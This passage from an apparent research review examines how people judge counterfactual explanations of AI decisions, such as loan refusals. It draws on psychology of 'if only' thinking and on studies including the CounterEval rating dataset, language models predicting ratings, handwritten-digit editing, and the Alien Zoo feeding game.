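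None of these experiments tests the two-histories prediction. A misclassified text has an unexpected output, but the reader has no earlier version that differs by one word, and so no normal version to restore.

### Should algorithms follow the same habits?

Miller (2017) reviewed the undoing experiments for AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that people commonly undo abnormal events when they judge causes. But the participants completed "if only" sentences rather than naming causes, so the findings apply more directly to counterfactual explanations of AI decisions than to causal ones.

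In 2019, Byrne argued that some counterfactuals help people more than others, and that psychological findings about the ones people create for themselves should guide which ones an AI system offers. In her recent review, she calls the points at which people readily change a story the "fault-lines" of the imagination, and stresses that different people make similar changes. Exceptional events and controllable choices are both such points. In her own example of an AI explanation, a bank customer could have got the loan by asking for $2,000 less, which was a choice the customer controlled.

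An algorithm could apply this advice by ranking the valid counterfactuals and preferring those that return something exceptional to normal. One existing method comes close, although it defines "normal" by a range of values for each feature. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) describes the steps:

1. Compare each feature of the input with its normal range, and list the features that fall outside it.
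2. For a feature on the list, take the nearest end of its normal range as the replacement value.
3. Find the smallest sets of replacements that are enough to get the desired prediction.

Suppose the normal range is 45,000 to 80,000 euros for income and 10,000 to 20,000 for the amount. Both of the refused man's figures are then abnormal. Either raising his income to 45,000 or lowering the amount to 20,000 is enough for approval, so the method returns two explanations with one change each. If the ranges came from his own past applications, it would return only the change in amount for the first history and only the change in income for the second, as the undoing account predicts for a human reader.

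The method assumes that abnormal features are responsible for the unwanted prediction. That may be reasonable for a medical test, where an abnormal reading is often a sign of illness. But the lender's formula subtracts 3 points for every 10,000 euros of loan, whether or not the amount is unusual. If the normal ranges were wide enough to include both of the man's figures, the lender would still refuse him, and the method would have nothing to change.

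A more general objection is that an explanation chosen because one feature is exceptional can mislead people about what the model weighs. The man would learn about the amount in the first history and about his income in the second, and each time he might conclude that this was what the lender cared about most. Both explanations are true, but the choice between them reflects his past and doesn't show how the formula weighs the two features.

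The consequences can be worse when the model relies on something that a person can't change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that, by focusing on the features that are easiest to change, counterfactual explanations might conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race. For example, a lender might ignore landlines and subtract 3 points from applicants of one ethnic group. A member of that group earns 45,000 euros and asks for 30,000, although he usually asks for 20,000. His score is 9 − 9 − 3 = −3, so the lender refuses him. The explanation "If you had asked for 20,000 euros, you would have got the loan" is valid, because that request brings the score to 9 − 6 − 3 = 0. It also changes the only unusual thing about his application. He would probably find it convincing, even though anyone outside the group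 with the same income would have got the full 30,000.

A defender of Byrne's position could reply that every short explanation leaves something out. The nearest counterfactual also depends on how the designer chooses to measure distance, and it would hide the lender's discrimination just as well if it changed the amount. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the nearest counterfactual is neutral, but the problem remains, because an explanation that matches the reader's own "if only" gives him less reason to look for another. Showing several valid explanations, including some that change features he can't control, would reduce this risk but make the letter longer.

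### Easy to imagine, hard to do

People may easily imagine undoing something that is difficult to change in real life. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* points out that two changes that look equivalent in the training data may not seem equivalent to the person concerned, and that how hard a change is to make varies across the population. Asking people about their circumstances helps only partly, because they may be unable to state every constraint that matters.

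*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* turns this idea into hypotheses, which its researchers set out to test in two-part interviews with 43 participants. One is that people prefer the explanation with the smallest weighted change,

$$\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-x'_i|,$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the original and altered values of feature $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is how difficult that person thinks it is to change the feature. Another is that each person has a limit $\alpha_i$ for each feature and is likely to reject any explanation that goes beyond it.

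For the refused man, the difficulty of the smaller loan is $1 \times w_{\text{amount}}$ and that of the higher income is $1.5 \times w_{\text{income}}$. He should prefer the income explanation only if he thinks changing the amount is more than one and a half times as hard, per 10,000 euros, as changing his income. If his limit for a rise in income is 10,000 euros, he should reject the income explanation whatever the weights, because it requires a rise of 15,000 euros.

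Now suppose he earned 45,000 euros until he lost his job, and can find only worse-paid work. His lower income is exceptional, and he can easily imagine still having the old salary, so the undoing account favours the income explanation. But he can't get the job back, so the weighted sum favours the smaller loan. Which explanation he prefers may depend on whether he wants to understand the refusal or to get a loan next month. An experiment that only asks people which explanation is better would not separate these two aims.

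### The missing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that varies how unusual the changed feature is in an explanation of an AI decision and measures how much people believe the explanation. Byrne's review cites none in its discussion of AI explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* mentions several factors, not including unusualness, that seem to affect user test results more than the counterfactuals themselves do: how well people know the subject, whether the task is a prediction or a diagnosis, and whether the features are categories or quantities. The claim that people will find an explanation more credible when it undoes something exceptional is therefore an inference from studies of accidents, robberies and other human events.

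The closest relevant experiment concerns features that are odd because of how the model uses them. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained simple classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" surprisingly counted towards a bad review, because buyers expect a part to fit and mention it mainly when it doesn't. This example is similar to the landline one but better documented. The classifiers were accurate on reviews they had not seen, so the link was real.

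Qu and colleagues gave six groups of 50 participants different combinations of tools for making sense of such words. One tool was a pie chart of how many good and bad reviews contained the word, and the others supplied example reviews or typical phrases. Participants who had only the pie chart could tell whether a word predicted a good or bad review, but they didn't find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. The groups that had the chart along with examples or phrases did best.

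This suggests that an applicant could learn from a lender's records that having a landline affects the decision and still find the explanation unsatisfying until someone tells him why it does. People may also make up a reason themselves. Qu and colleagues cite an experiment by Schuff and others in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as if they were important, and participants invented explanations for them. But these studies used explanations that list important words and have no "if" part to imagine, so they can only help explain how people judge the "then" part of a counterfactual.

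A direct test would be fairly easy to run, with half of the participants reading the man's first history and half the second. Everyone would then see the same refusal and rate how far they believe "if you had asked for 20,000 euros". The undoing account predicts higher ratings in the first group. If the effect were as large as the 0.39 standard deviations that Fillon and colleagues found for counterfactual thoughts, the experiment would need a little over 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Participants could also rate separately whether the smaller request could have happened and whether it would have changed the decision, which would show which part of the explanation the history affects.

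## Ratings of believable and unbelievable explanations

Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate separately whether a suggested change is realistic and whether it would work, although not to study unusual inputs. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, they put together 30 short scenarios, each with a counterfactual explanation, and had 206 people recruited online rate all of them on eight scales. They published the ratings as a dataset called CounterEval.

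### Thirty explanations and eight scales

Each scenario describes a person and an outcome, then lists changes that would lead to a better one. In one scenario, the rater imagines being a 31-year-old with an increased risk of diabetes and sees five medical readings, with normal ranges for most of them. The suggested changes are to "decrease your glucose level from 173 to 130" and to raise insulin from 160 to 181. The first change would bring glucose down to the top of its normal range, but the second would push insulin above the normal limit of 166 shown to the rater, so a careful rater has some reason to doubt the advice.

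Most of the explanations came from two algorithms, DiCE and CoDiCE, which the researchers ran on standard datasets about income and diabetes. They also edited some explanations and wrote others by hand to get clear examples of good and bad ones. Domnich's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (2025), describes how they did this for each scale.

| Scale | What raters judged | How the researchers made some explanations worse |
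|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How well the scenario explains how to reach a different outcome | They didn't vary it directly |
| Feasibility | Whether the changes are practical and realistic | They changed the person's age, lowered the level of education or made huge changes to income |
| Consistency | Whether the parts of the explanation fit together | They moved linked features, such as hours studied and average grade, in opposite directions |
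| Completeness | Whether the explanation is sufficient | They left out several steps |
| Trust | Whether the changes would bring about the outcome | They suggested changes that were unlikely to work |
| Understandability | Whether the rater understood the wording | They kept the wording clear throughout |
| Fairness | Whether the explanation avoids bias and sensitive features | They changed features such as gender or age |
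| Complexity | Whether the level of detail is right | They listed very few changes or a great many |

The complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), and the other scales ran from 1 to 6. The questionnaire took 42 minutes on average. The researchers removed 10 people who showed at least three signs of careless answering, such as rating it feasible to change your place of birth. That left 196 people and 5,880 sets of ratings.

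These raters saw trust defined as "I believe that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome", rather than as confidence in a system, its usual meaning. Trust in this sense is close to accepting the "then" part of a counterfactual explanation, and feasibility is close to accepting the "if" part, but neither match is exact. A change can be easy to imagine but infeasible, like getting back a lost job. In the diabetes scenario, the desired outcome is a lower risk of diabetes, so raters could answer the trust question from what they knew about diabetes, without thinking about a model. This problem mostly disappears with a refused loan, because the outcome is the lender's decision.

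### Feasibility, trust and satisfaction

The average explanation scored 3.0 out of 6 for satisfaction, but scenario averages ranged from 1.4 to 5.2, so raters clearly distinguished good explanations from bad ones. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, used linear regression to examine which of the other seven ratings went with satisfaction. This method predicts satisfaction by multiplying each rating by a coefficient and adding up the results. A coefficient of 0.36 means that one extra point on that rating goes with 0.36 points more satisfaction if the other ratings stay the same.

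| Scale | Average rating | Coefficient | Coefficient without feasibility and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.16 | 0.36 | – |
| Feasibility | 3.27 | 0.36 | – |
| Completeness | 3.38 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | −0.26 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Consistency | 3.69 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Fairness | 3.89 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Understandability | 4.82 | −0.07 | −0.08 |

Together, the seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction (R² = 0.757). Feasibility and trust had by far the largest coefficients, and the coefficient for fairness could have been due to chance. The negative coefficient for understandability is less surprising than it looks, because the scale was mainly meant to check that people could follow the English, and someone can understand a bad explanation.

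When the researchers left out feasibility and trust, the other five ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction. The coefficients for completeness, consistency and fairness rose sharply, which suggests that these ratings overlap with the two omitted ratings. Feasibility and trust are the best predictors of satisfaction, but they add only about 18 percentage points to the variation that the other five explain.

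The regression also adds up feasibility and trust, so a high rating for one can offset a low rating for the other, whereas a reviewer who finds an explanation credible has to accept both parts of it. Suppose a rater gives the explanation "if you had had a landline, we would have approved the loan" a 6 for feasibility, because anyone can order a landline, but a 1 for trust and average ratings for everything else. The regression predicts a satisfaction of 3.2, slightly above the average of 3.0, even though the rater doesn't believe the explanation.

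That prediction is probably wrong, but the ratings aren't conclusive. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can represent a rule that both ratings must be high. Domnich and colleagues trained one, and it predicted satisfaction slightly better than the regression when they held back a random fifth of the ratings for testing. It did much worse when they held back whole scenarios, with an R² of 0.55 compared with 0.72, so whatever extra pattern it had found did not carry over well to new explanations.

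### One impression or several judgements?

Almost all the ratings rose and fell together. Domnich and colleagues used factor analysis to look for a few hidden influences, called factors, that could explain these correlations. The three factors they found accounted for 66% of the variation in the seven ratings. The first was strongly linked to trust (a loading of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect link), feasibility (0.78) and consistency (0.77), and somewhat less strongly to fairness (0.69) and completeness (0.63). Understandability was mostly linked to the second factor. Complexity was almost unrelated to the first factor and only moderately linked to the third.

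The scales closest to the "if" part and the "then" part of the two-part account of credibility loaded on the same factor. People may judge the two parts separately, but these ratings don't show that they do.

One likely reason is a halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects how people rate its separate qualities. Domnich and colleagues think that people graded each explanation as a whole. The questionnaire may have encouraged this, because its scales always appeared in the same order, with satisfaction first. By the time raters reached the trust question, they had already given an overall verdict and may have wanted their other answers to agree with it. The order also means that the regression can't show that feasibility and trust make people satisfied, because it predicts satisfaction from answers people gave afterwards.

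The choice of scenarios could produce the same pattern without any halo effect. An explanation that requires someone to become younger is infeasible and also uses age, a sensitive feature, so it deserves low ratings for both feasibility and fairness. With only 30 scenarios, a few cases like this can make the two ratings correlate.

Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by using explanations that are good in one respect and bad in the other, such as the earlier examples of the landline and the income of 300,000 euros. If people rated the landline as less feasible because they doubted it would help, that would be a halo effect.

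The raters' backgrounds may also have mattered. Domnich and colleagues grouped raters with similar rating patterns and found that the groups differed in medical background (p = 0.016) and experience with machine learning (p = 0.030), but not in age or education. This evidence is weak because the researchers tested six characteristics, and neither result would pass the 0.008 threshold that a standard correction for six tests requires. Only 25 of the 206 raters had any medical background, and only 17 worked in machine learning or were studying a related field. The tests also don't show how the experts' ratings differed. Domnich and colleagues suggest that experts are more critical, but they base this on other research.

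### No model to check against

The most important limit of CounterEval is that raters never saw a model. They couldn't feed the altered readings into a classifier or watch it decide other cases, so a high trust rating shows only that the explanation sounded right to them, not that it was valid, let alone faithful.

The explanations were not necessarily valid, even though an algorithm produced most of them. In tests in Domnich's thesis, only 54% of DiCE's counterfactuals for the diabetes data and 78% of those for the income data changed the model's prediction. CoDiCE, Domnich's own method, reached 92% to 100% on the same data. Explanations that the researchers edited or wrote by hand do not necessarily describe any model's behaviour.

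This was a reasonable choice for a study of what people find convincing, because it let the researchers include explanations that an algorithm might rarely produce. But it creates a problem for anyone who uses the ratings to choose between explanations. Every scenario with a low fairness rating also had a low satisfaction rating. If a lender's model does depend on gender, "if you had been a man, we would have approved the loan" may be the most important thing a female applicant could learn. Raters would probably score it low on both scales, so a lender that picked explanations by their expected ratings would send her a different one.

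### Language models as raters

Surveying 200 people for 42 minutes each is expensive, so Domnich and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the ratings. They averaged the ratings for each scenario on each scale and grouped the 240 averages into low, medium and high. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. GPT-4, without any training on the ratings, was right 63% of the time in one test and 58% in another. Llama 3 70B, an openly available model, reached 85% and 81% after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on some of the ratings.

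In the first test, the model could already have seen the same scenario rated on other scales. In the second, the scenarios were new to it. The results for Llama 3 70B on five of the scales were as follows.

| Scale | First test, before and after fine-tuning | New scenarios, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 54% → 100% | 92% → 100% |
| Satisfaction | 67% → 96% | 50% → 88% |
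| Completeness | 33% → 83% | 33% → 75% |
| Feasibility | 79% → 96% | 54% → 67% |
| Trust | 50% → 67% | 50% → 50% |

After fine-tuning, trust was the hardest scale to predict in both tests, and for new scenarios the training made no difference. The score for feasibility may have dropped from 96% to 67% because the model had seen no ratings of the new scenarios. People's ratings of a scenario tend to agree across scales, so a model that has seen some of them can guess the rest. The model scored perfectly on understandability, but no scenario averaged below 3.9 on that scale, so it never had to recognise a low rating.

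Domnich and colleagues think feasibility and trust are hard to rate because it is often unclear whether changing a category, such as a level of education, would bring about the outcome. But the test sets, which the researchers ran four times, contained only six examples for each scale, so one example could shift a score by about 17 percentage points. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Researchers would need many more scenarios to find out.

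The researchers also fine-tuned the model to imitate four individual raters. It matched three of them about 90% of the time and the fourth only 66% of the time. Domnich and colleagues mention work by other researchers in which seven language models replaced the human participants in an earlier study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced some of that study's conclusions.

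Even a language model that predicted people's ratings perfectly would predict only how convincing they find an explanation. Domnich and colleagues warn that designers who optimise explanations for such a model may produce ones that the model rates highly but people do not. Even when people find an explanation convincing, designers need to check separately that it is valid.

### Realistic, practical and wanted

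Several other studies have measured parts of what CounterEval measures. In *Capturing Users' Reality* (2021), Förster, Hühn and colleagues designed an algorithm to produce coherent counterfactual explanations. According to Domnich and colleagues, 46 participants judged how realistic and typical the explanations were. The participants found them coherent and suitable for explaining the situation.

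"Coherent" means different things in the two projects. In a later article, *User-centric explainable AI*, Förster and colleagues write that people find a counterfactual explanation coherent if the scenario it presents is realistic or typical. The consistency scale in CounterEval measures only whether the parts of an explanation fit together. An explanation that gives a shop assistant an income of a million euros and a correspondingly high tax bill is consistent in this sense but not typical. Förster and colleagues' idea of coherence is therefore closer to what the feasibility scale measures, and their result fits the finding that explanations rated as more feasible also tend to be rated as more satisfying.

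Domnich and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden, which compared methods for producing counterfactual explanations by asking 500 people online how practical they found the results. People can judge whether a change is realistic or practical without having an opinion on what the model would do next.

People don't always want a counterfactual explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) ran two studies of decisions about loan applications and online advertisements. They asked people to choose between explanations that differed in several ways at once, to measure how much each difference mattered. People generally preferred a list of the features that had contributed most to the decision. They disliked counterfactual explanations less after a negative decision, such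 as a refused loan.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this from research showing that people prefer to think about what is the case rather than what isn't. A counterfactual explanation of an advertisement describes what would have kept someone from seeing it, which few people want to know. A counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal describes how the applicant could have got the loan, so the same preference favours it. CounterEval contains only explanations of how to reach a better outcome, so its ratings may be higher than the same people would give to counterfactual explanations of good news.

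Both projects also suggest that shorter explanations are not necessarily better. Ramon and colleagues compared explanations with three and six features and found that people tolerated some complexity. CounterEval's raters found the explanations slightly too simple on average and were a little more satisfied with the ones they considered more complex. When a nearest counterfactual changes only one or two features, readers may wonder whether so small a change would be enough.

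### Valid explanations that people doubted

CounterEval can't show how people react to an explanation that is strange but true of the model. A 2024 study by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, comes closer. They trained a model on loan applications and showed 252 Americans explanations of 12 refusals. They used FACET, a method which guarantees that the model will approve any application that meets the conditions in the explanation.

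Half of the participants saw explanations with a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854. The others saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The researchers also presented the explanations as a table of numbers, as sentences or as a diagram.

Ranges made people more satisfied, increased their trust in the algorithm's decisions, and helped them predict those decisions. Leaving aside any effect of presentation, the type of explanation accounted for about 16% of the variation in satisfaction and 6% of the variation in trust. Presentation on its own had no measurable effect on either, although people finished the questions about two minutes faster with diagrams than with sentences. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Festor and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people benefit from explanations that give ranges. A range contains more information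 than a single value, so its advantage may have little to do with believability. Trust also meant something different here, because participants said whether they trusted the algorithm's decisions, not whether they believed the explanation.

In answers to open questions, 69 of the 252 participants (27%) said they were confused about why the explanations suggested particular values. They objected especially to advice that went against their expectations, such as asking for a larger loan to get approved. One participant found the explanation clear but wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". VanNostrand and colleagues deliberately included some counterintuitive explanations, so the 27% is not an estimate of how often real lenders' explanations would confuse people.

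These people seem to have believed the explanation that the model would approve the larger loan but objected that it shouldn't, and a few suspected that the system was "sketchy" or "predatory". A person who reads that a strange change would alter a decision can doubt either the explanation or the model. VanNostrand and colleagues told participants not to rely on their assumptions and paid them for correct answers. This would have pushed participants towards doubting the model, but an applicant who receives a letter from a bank has no such incentive.

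VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a strange rule can have a sensible reason, for example if a bank refuses small loans because they aren't profitable. They write that without the reason, people question explanations that don't fit their assumptions. Including the reason would tell the applicant something true about the lender, but the algorithm that finds the explanation has no information about it, so someone would have to supply it.

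Another approach is to avoid strange explanations. CoDiCE does this with a score called directional coherence:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sgn}\bigl((x^*_i-x_i)(x'_i-x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $x_i$ is the original value of feature $i$ and $x^*_i$ is its value in the counterfactual. The value $x'_i$ lies in the direction that makes the desired outcome more likely when only that feature changes. A feature adds 1 to the sum if the counterfactual moves it in that direction, subtracts 1 if the counterfactual moves it the other way, and adds nothing if it stays the same. The search favours counterfactuals with a high score.

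The expected directions normally come from the model, so if the model prefers larger loans, "ask for more" would be a coherent explanation. But users can specify their own directions, which override the model's. Suppose an applicant asks for 5,000 euros from the bank that refuses small loans, and the designer has specified that smaller loans should be easier to get. The search would then tend to avoid "if you had asked for 10,000 euros" and choose another valid change, such as a higher income, if there is one. The applicant would find that easier to believe, but he wouldn't learn that he had asked for too little.

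## Smallest change or typical example: two experiments

Most algorithms look for the nearest counterfactual, and their designers often assume people will find it the most plausible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* traces this assumption to David Lewis's work on close possible worlds. Other designers expect people to prefer counterfactuals that are typical of the data.

A nearest counterfactual can end up far from any real example because the standard search ignores what real examples look like. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, show this for simple linear models. Minimising the squared loss plus the squared distance is the same as assuming that counterfactuals follow a bell curve centred on the original input, wherever that input happens to lie. They propose treating the original $x$ and the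 altered $x'$ as two related draws from the same data. If the data have a mean of $\mu$, it follows from their formula that, before the search takes the wanted decision into account, the expected altered input is

$$E[x'\mid x]=\mu+\alpha\,(x-\mu)$$

The designer sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 starts the search near the original input, and a value near 0 starts it near the average of the data. For example, if applicants earn 50,000 euros on average and one of them earns 30,000, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 starts the search at 40,000. The designer can easily trade nearness for typicality by changing $\alpha$, but the formula doesn't show which of them makes an explanation more believable. Two experiments from 2022 are relevant to this question, and their results seem to conflict.

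### Correcting misread images by hand

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals themselves. They trained a neural network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The network misread 107 of the test images, and the researchers picked 50 of these at random. They recruited 42 computer science students in Dublin to correct all 50 with a simple drawing tool that could add or erase pixels.

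For each image, the students saw the right answer and the network's wrong one (for example, 5 and 3). Half were told to make changes that would "help the program correctly label the image", and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed.

A pilot study used QuickDraw, a collection of doodles that people had 20 seconds to draw. The network was trained to recognise bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas, and five students corrected 30 doodles it had misclassified. The two studies produced 2,250 edited images. For each original, Delaney and colleagues averaged the students' versions into one image to compare with the one produced by each of four algorithms.

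| | How it finds the altered image | Network's confidence in the new label | Typicality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | Balances the loss against the distance, as Wachter and colleagues proposed | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| CEM-PN | Makes few, small changes and stays close to real images | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| VLK | Does the same, but also moves towards typical images of the right class | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Revise | Searches among images that a generative model can produce | 0.33 | 0.32 |
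| Students | Draw and erase by hand | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The scores are for the digits. The researchers measured confidence by running the network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. The typicality score is a version of the local outlier factor in which a higher number means the digit is more typical of the data.

The researchers measured the size of each edit by its L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in all the pixels, and its L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By both measures, the students changed the digits significantly more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK did (p < 0.001). Revise made larger changes than the students by L1 and about the same by L2. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the algorithms that aim for small edits. The results for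 the doodles were much the same.

The students' edits also made more visual sense. When the network misclassified a doodle of a helicopter as a mushroom, the students added rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways a person would hardly notice. The students also drew the missing part of an unfinished pizza that the network had misclassified as a mushroom.

To test whether people were drawing towards a typical member of the right class, Delaney and colleagues had another algorithm select typical images, called prototypes. They then compared each edited image $A$ with a prototype $B$:

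$$k(A,B)=\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

Here $g_A$ is the gradient of the network's loss for image $A$, which determines how training on that image would adjust the network's weights. The similarity is 1 if training on either image would adjust the weights in the same direction. By this measure, the students' images were closer to the prototypes than the images from any of the four algorithms, for both digits and doodles.

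### What the drawings can show

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactual explanations that rely on prototypes. However, the students only made counterfactuals, and nobody judged the ones the algorithms made. A helicopter with a few invisible changes would probably convince no one, but the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated an edit halfway between that and a full set of rotor blades.

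The instructions also gave the students a good reason to make large edits, because they could not test their drawings on the network and so could not know how small a change would be enough. Someone with one attempt at getting a program to recognise a 5 would sensibly draw a very clear 5. This may also be why the instruction to change as little as possible had a limited effect. The abstract of the journal version attributes the difference between people and algorithms to their "explanation goals", so the same people might make smaller edits if they had a different goal.

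Averaging the students' drawings has two effects on the results. The average of several edits can never be further from the original than the edits themselves are on average:

$$\Bigl\lVert \tfrac1n\sum_j x'_j-x\Bigr\rVert\;\le\;\tfrac1n\sum_j\lVert x'_j-x\rVert$$

The finding that people make larger edits is therefore reliable, because the typical student changed the image at least as much as the average indicates. It is less certain that people draw typical members of a class, because averaging tends to cancel out one student's shaky line or odd loop, and the combined image may be more typical than most of the individual drawings.

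Which counterfactuals count as most typical also depends on the measure. Delaney and colleagues applied five measures to two sets of images. The students' counterfactuals were the most typical in six of the ten comparisons, and Revise's were in the other four, including both that used the local outlier factor. On that measure, the students' digits were barely more typical than Min-Edit's. A designer who used it to predict what people find plausible would choose Revise, even though the network had little confidence in the new labels of Revise's digits and Revise produced no counterfactual for many of the doodles.

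Finally, the edits were large only when measured in pixels. Rotor blades take many pixels to draw, but a person sees them as one missing part. Delaney and colleagues suggest that people do look for a minimal difference, but a difference in meaning. This limits how far the study applies to loans. The features in a loan application, such as income and amount, are already meaningful to people, so a search for the nearest counterfactual is less likely to return a change that nobody would notice.

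Delaney and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues, in which people received examples instead of drawing them. The 1,150 participants drew objects such as avocados for a classifier. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, seeing other people's avocados improved participants' understanding of the system, but seeing drawings from other classes, such as pears, did not. The avocados were typical members of the right class, which the Dublin students also seem to have been aiming for.

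### Feeding aliens

The second experiment gave people counterfactuals in a world they knew nothing about. Kuhl and colleagues built an online game called the Alien Zoo, in which the player looks after a group of aliens and must work out what to feed them. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses between zero and six leaves of each of five plants. The group grows or shrinks depending on how good the diet is. After every second round, the player sees a diet that would have worked better for each of the last two choices.

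Half of the players saw nearest counterfactuals. The other half saw data-typical ones, which came from the same search with an added condition:

$$\arg\min_{x_{\mathrm{cf}}}\;\ell\bigl(h(x_{\mathrm{cf}}),y'\bigr)+C\cdot\theta(x_{\mathrm{cf}},x)\qquad\text{subject to }x_{\mathrm{cf}}\in\mathcal{P}$$

Without the condition, this is the usual trade-off between a loss $\ell$ and a distance $\theta$ with weight $C$, where $h$ is the model and $y'$ is the desired output. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the inputs that count as plausible, which in this experiment were only the combinations of plants in the model's training data.

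A hidden rule set the growth rate, which rose in proportion to the number of leaves of plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference. The researchers generated data from this rule and used a sample of 10,922 rows to train a decision tree with at most four yes-or-no questions in a row. Each round, the group's new size was its previous size multiplied by the tree's prediction, a number between 0 and 2. Players started with 10 aliens and could never have fewer than 2.

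An invented example shows how the two kinds of feedback could differ, assuming that the tree had learned the rule perfectly.

| Leaves of each plant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's choice | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Data-typical counterfactual | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two suggestions are equally good for the aliens, because both add the missing leaf of plant 4. The first changes nothing else, while the second also changes plants 1, 3 and 5, and the player can't tell that these changes are unnecessary.

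Kuhl and colleagues expected data-typical feedback to work better, because repeatedly seeing real examples should give players a more accurate picture of the data. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. After removing 26 who seemed careless, they had 40 players in the nearest group and 34 in the data-typical group.

### Better feeding, but not better knowledge

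Players with nearest counterfactuals ended up with more aliens. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the rounds (F(11, 792) = 2.119, p = .017), but the effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation that the other effects in the analysis left unexplained (partial η² = 0.029). Averaged over the whole game, the difference was not significant (F = 2.586, p = .112).

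The groups differed significantly only in the last two rounds, by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 (p = .012) and 1.10 in round 12 (p < .001). The article gives t values of 4.040 for round 11 and 2.530 for round 12, which fit the other figures only if they are swapped. A t of 2.530 gives p = .012 without correction for testing twelve rounds. A standard correction would raise that to about .14, while the difference in round 12 would easily remain significant.

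Each round multiplies the size of a player's group, so a player who finds a good diet in round 6 may be far ahead by round 12. A gap that appears late in the game may therefore reflect earlier learning. For the same reason, a few very successful players can greatly raise the average for their experimental condition.

After the game, players said which plants they thought were relevant and which irrelevant, and rated the feedback. Higher ratings mean stronger agreement.

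| | Nearest | Data-typical | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about relevant plants, out of 5 | 2.85 | 3.21 | .255 |
| Correct answers about irrelevant plants, out of 5 | 3.13 | 3.18 | .643 |
| The feedback helped me increase the group | 3.70 | 3.64 | .968 |
| I could make use of the feedback | 3.78 | 3.61 | .513 |
| The feedback would help others | 3.75 | 3.65 | .631 |
| I understood the feedback | 3.98 | 4.12 | .200 |

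None of these differences is significant. If anything, the data-typical group knew slightly more about the plants, even though it fed the aliens worse. Guessing would give 2.5 correct answers. The data-typical group beat this for both relevant and irrelevant plants, while the nearest group beat it only for irrelevant ones. Novices therefore learned to make better choices from nearest counterfactuals, but they couldn't explain the rule any better.

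### Does a near alternative feel more plausible?

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the nearest counterfactuals worked better because they felt more plausible. They cite psychological research in which people found an imagined alternative more plausible the more it seemed to resemble what had happened. A nearest counterfactual stays close to the player's own choice, whereas a data-typical one may differ considerably. Delaney and colleagues are more doubtful about this link, and write that psychologists have not commonly equated plausibility with similarity.

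The experiment can't show whether this is right, because nobody asked the players how plausible the feedback seemed. If nearest counterfactuals had felt more plausible, players might also have rated them as more helpful or easier to use, and they didn't. This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because with groups of 40 and 34 players, the experiment was likely to detect only fairly large differences. Based on the standard errors, the true difference on the question about making use of the feedback could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 points in favour of the data-typical group to 0.8 points in favour of the nearest group.

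The questions may also have been poor at detecting differences of any kind. In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), Kuhl describes a later Alien Zoo experiment in which players saw what would have been better, what would have been worse, both, or no explanation. The players who saw what would have been better did best in the game, but the groups' subjective ratings did not differ, even between players who had received explanations and those who had not. If the ratings could not separate an explanation from no explanation, they would probably have missed a difference in plausibility too.

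Kuhl and colleagues offer two other possible reasons for their result. Players who see how little they needed to change may feel that they just missed a better outcome, like the traveller in Kahneman and Tversky's story who misses his flight by five minutes. They may then try harder. Or the larger differences in the data-typical feedback may have been harder to process.

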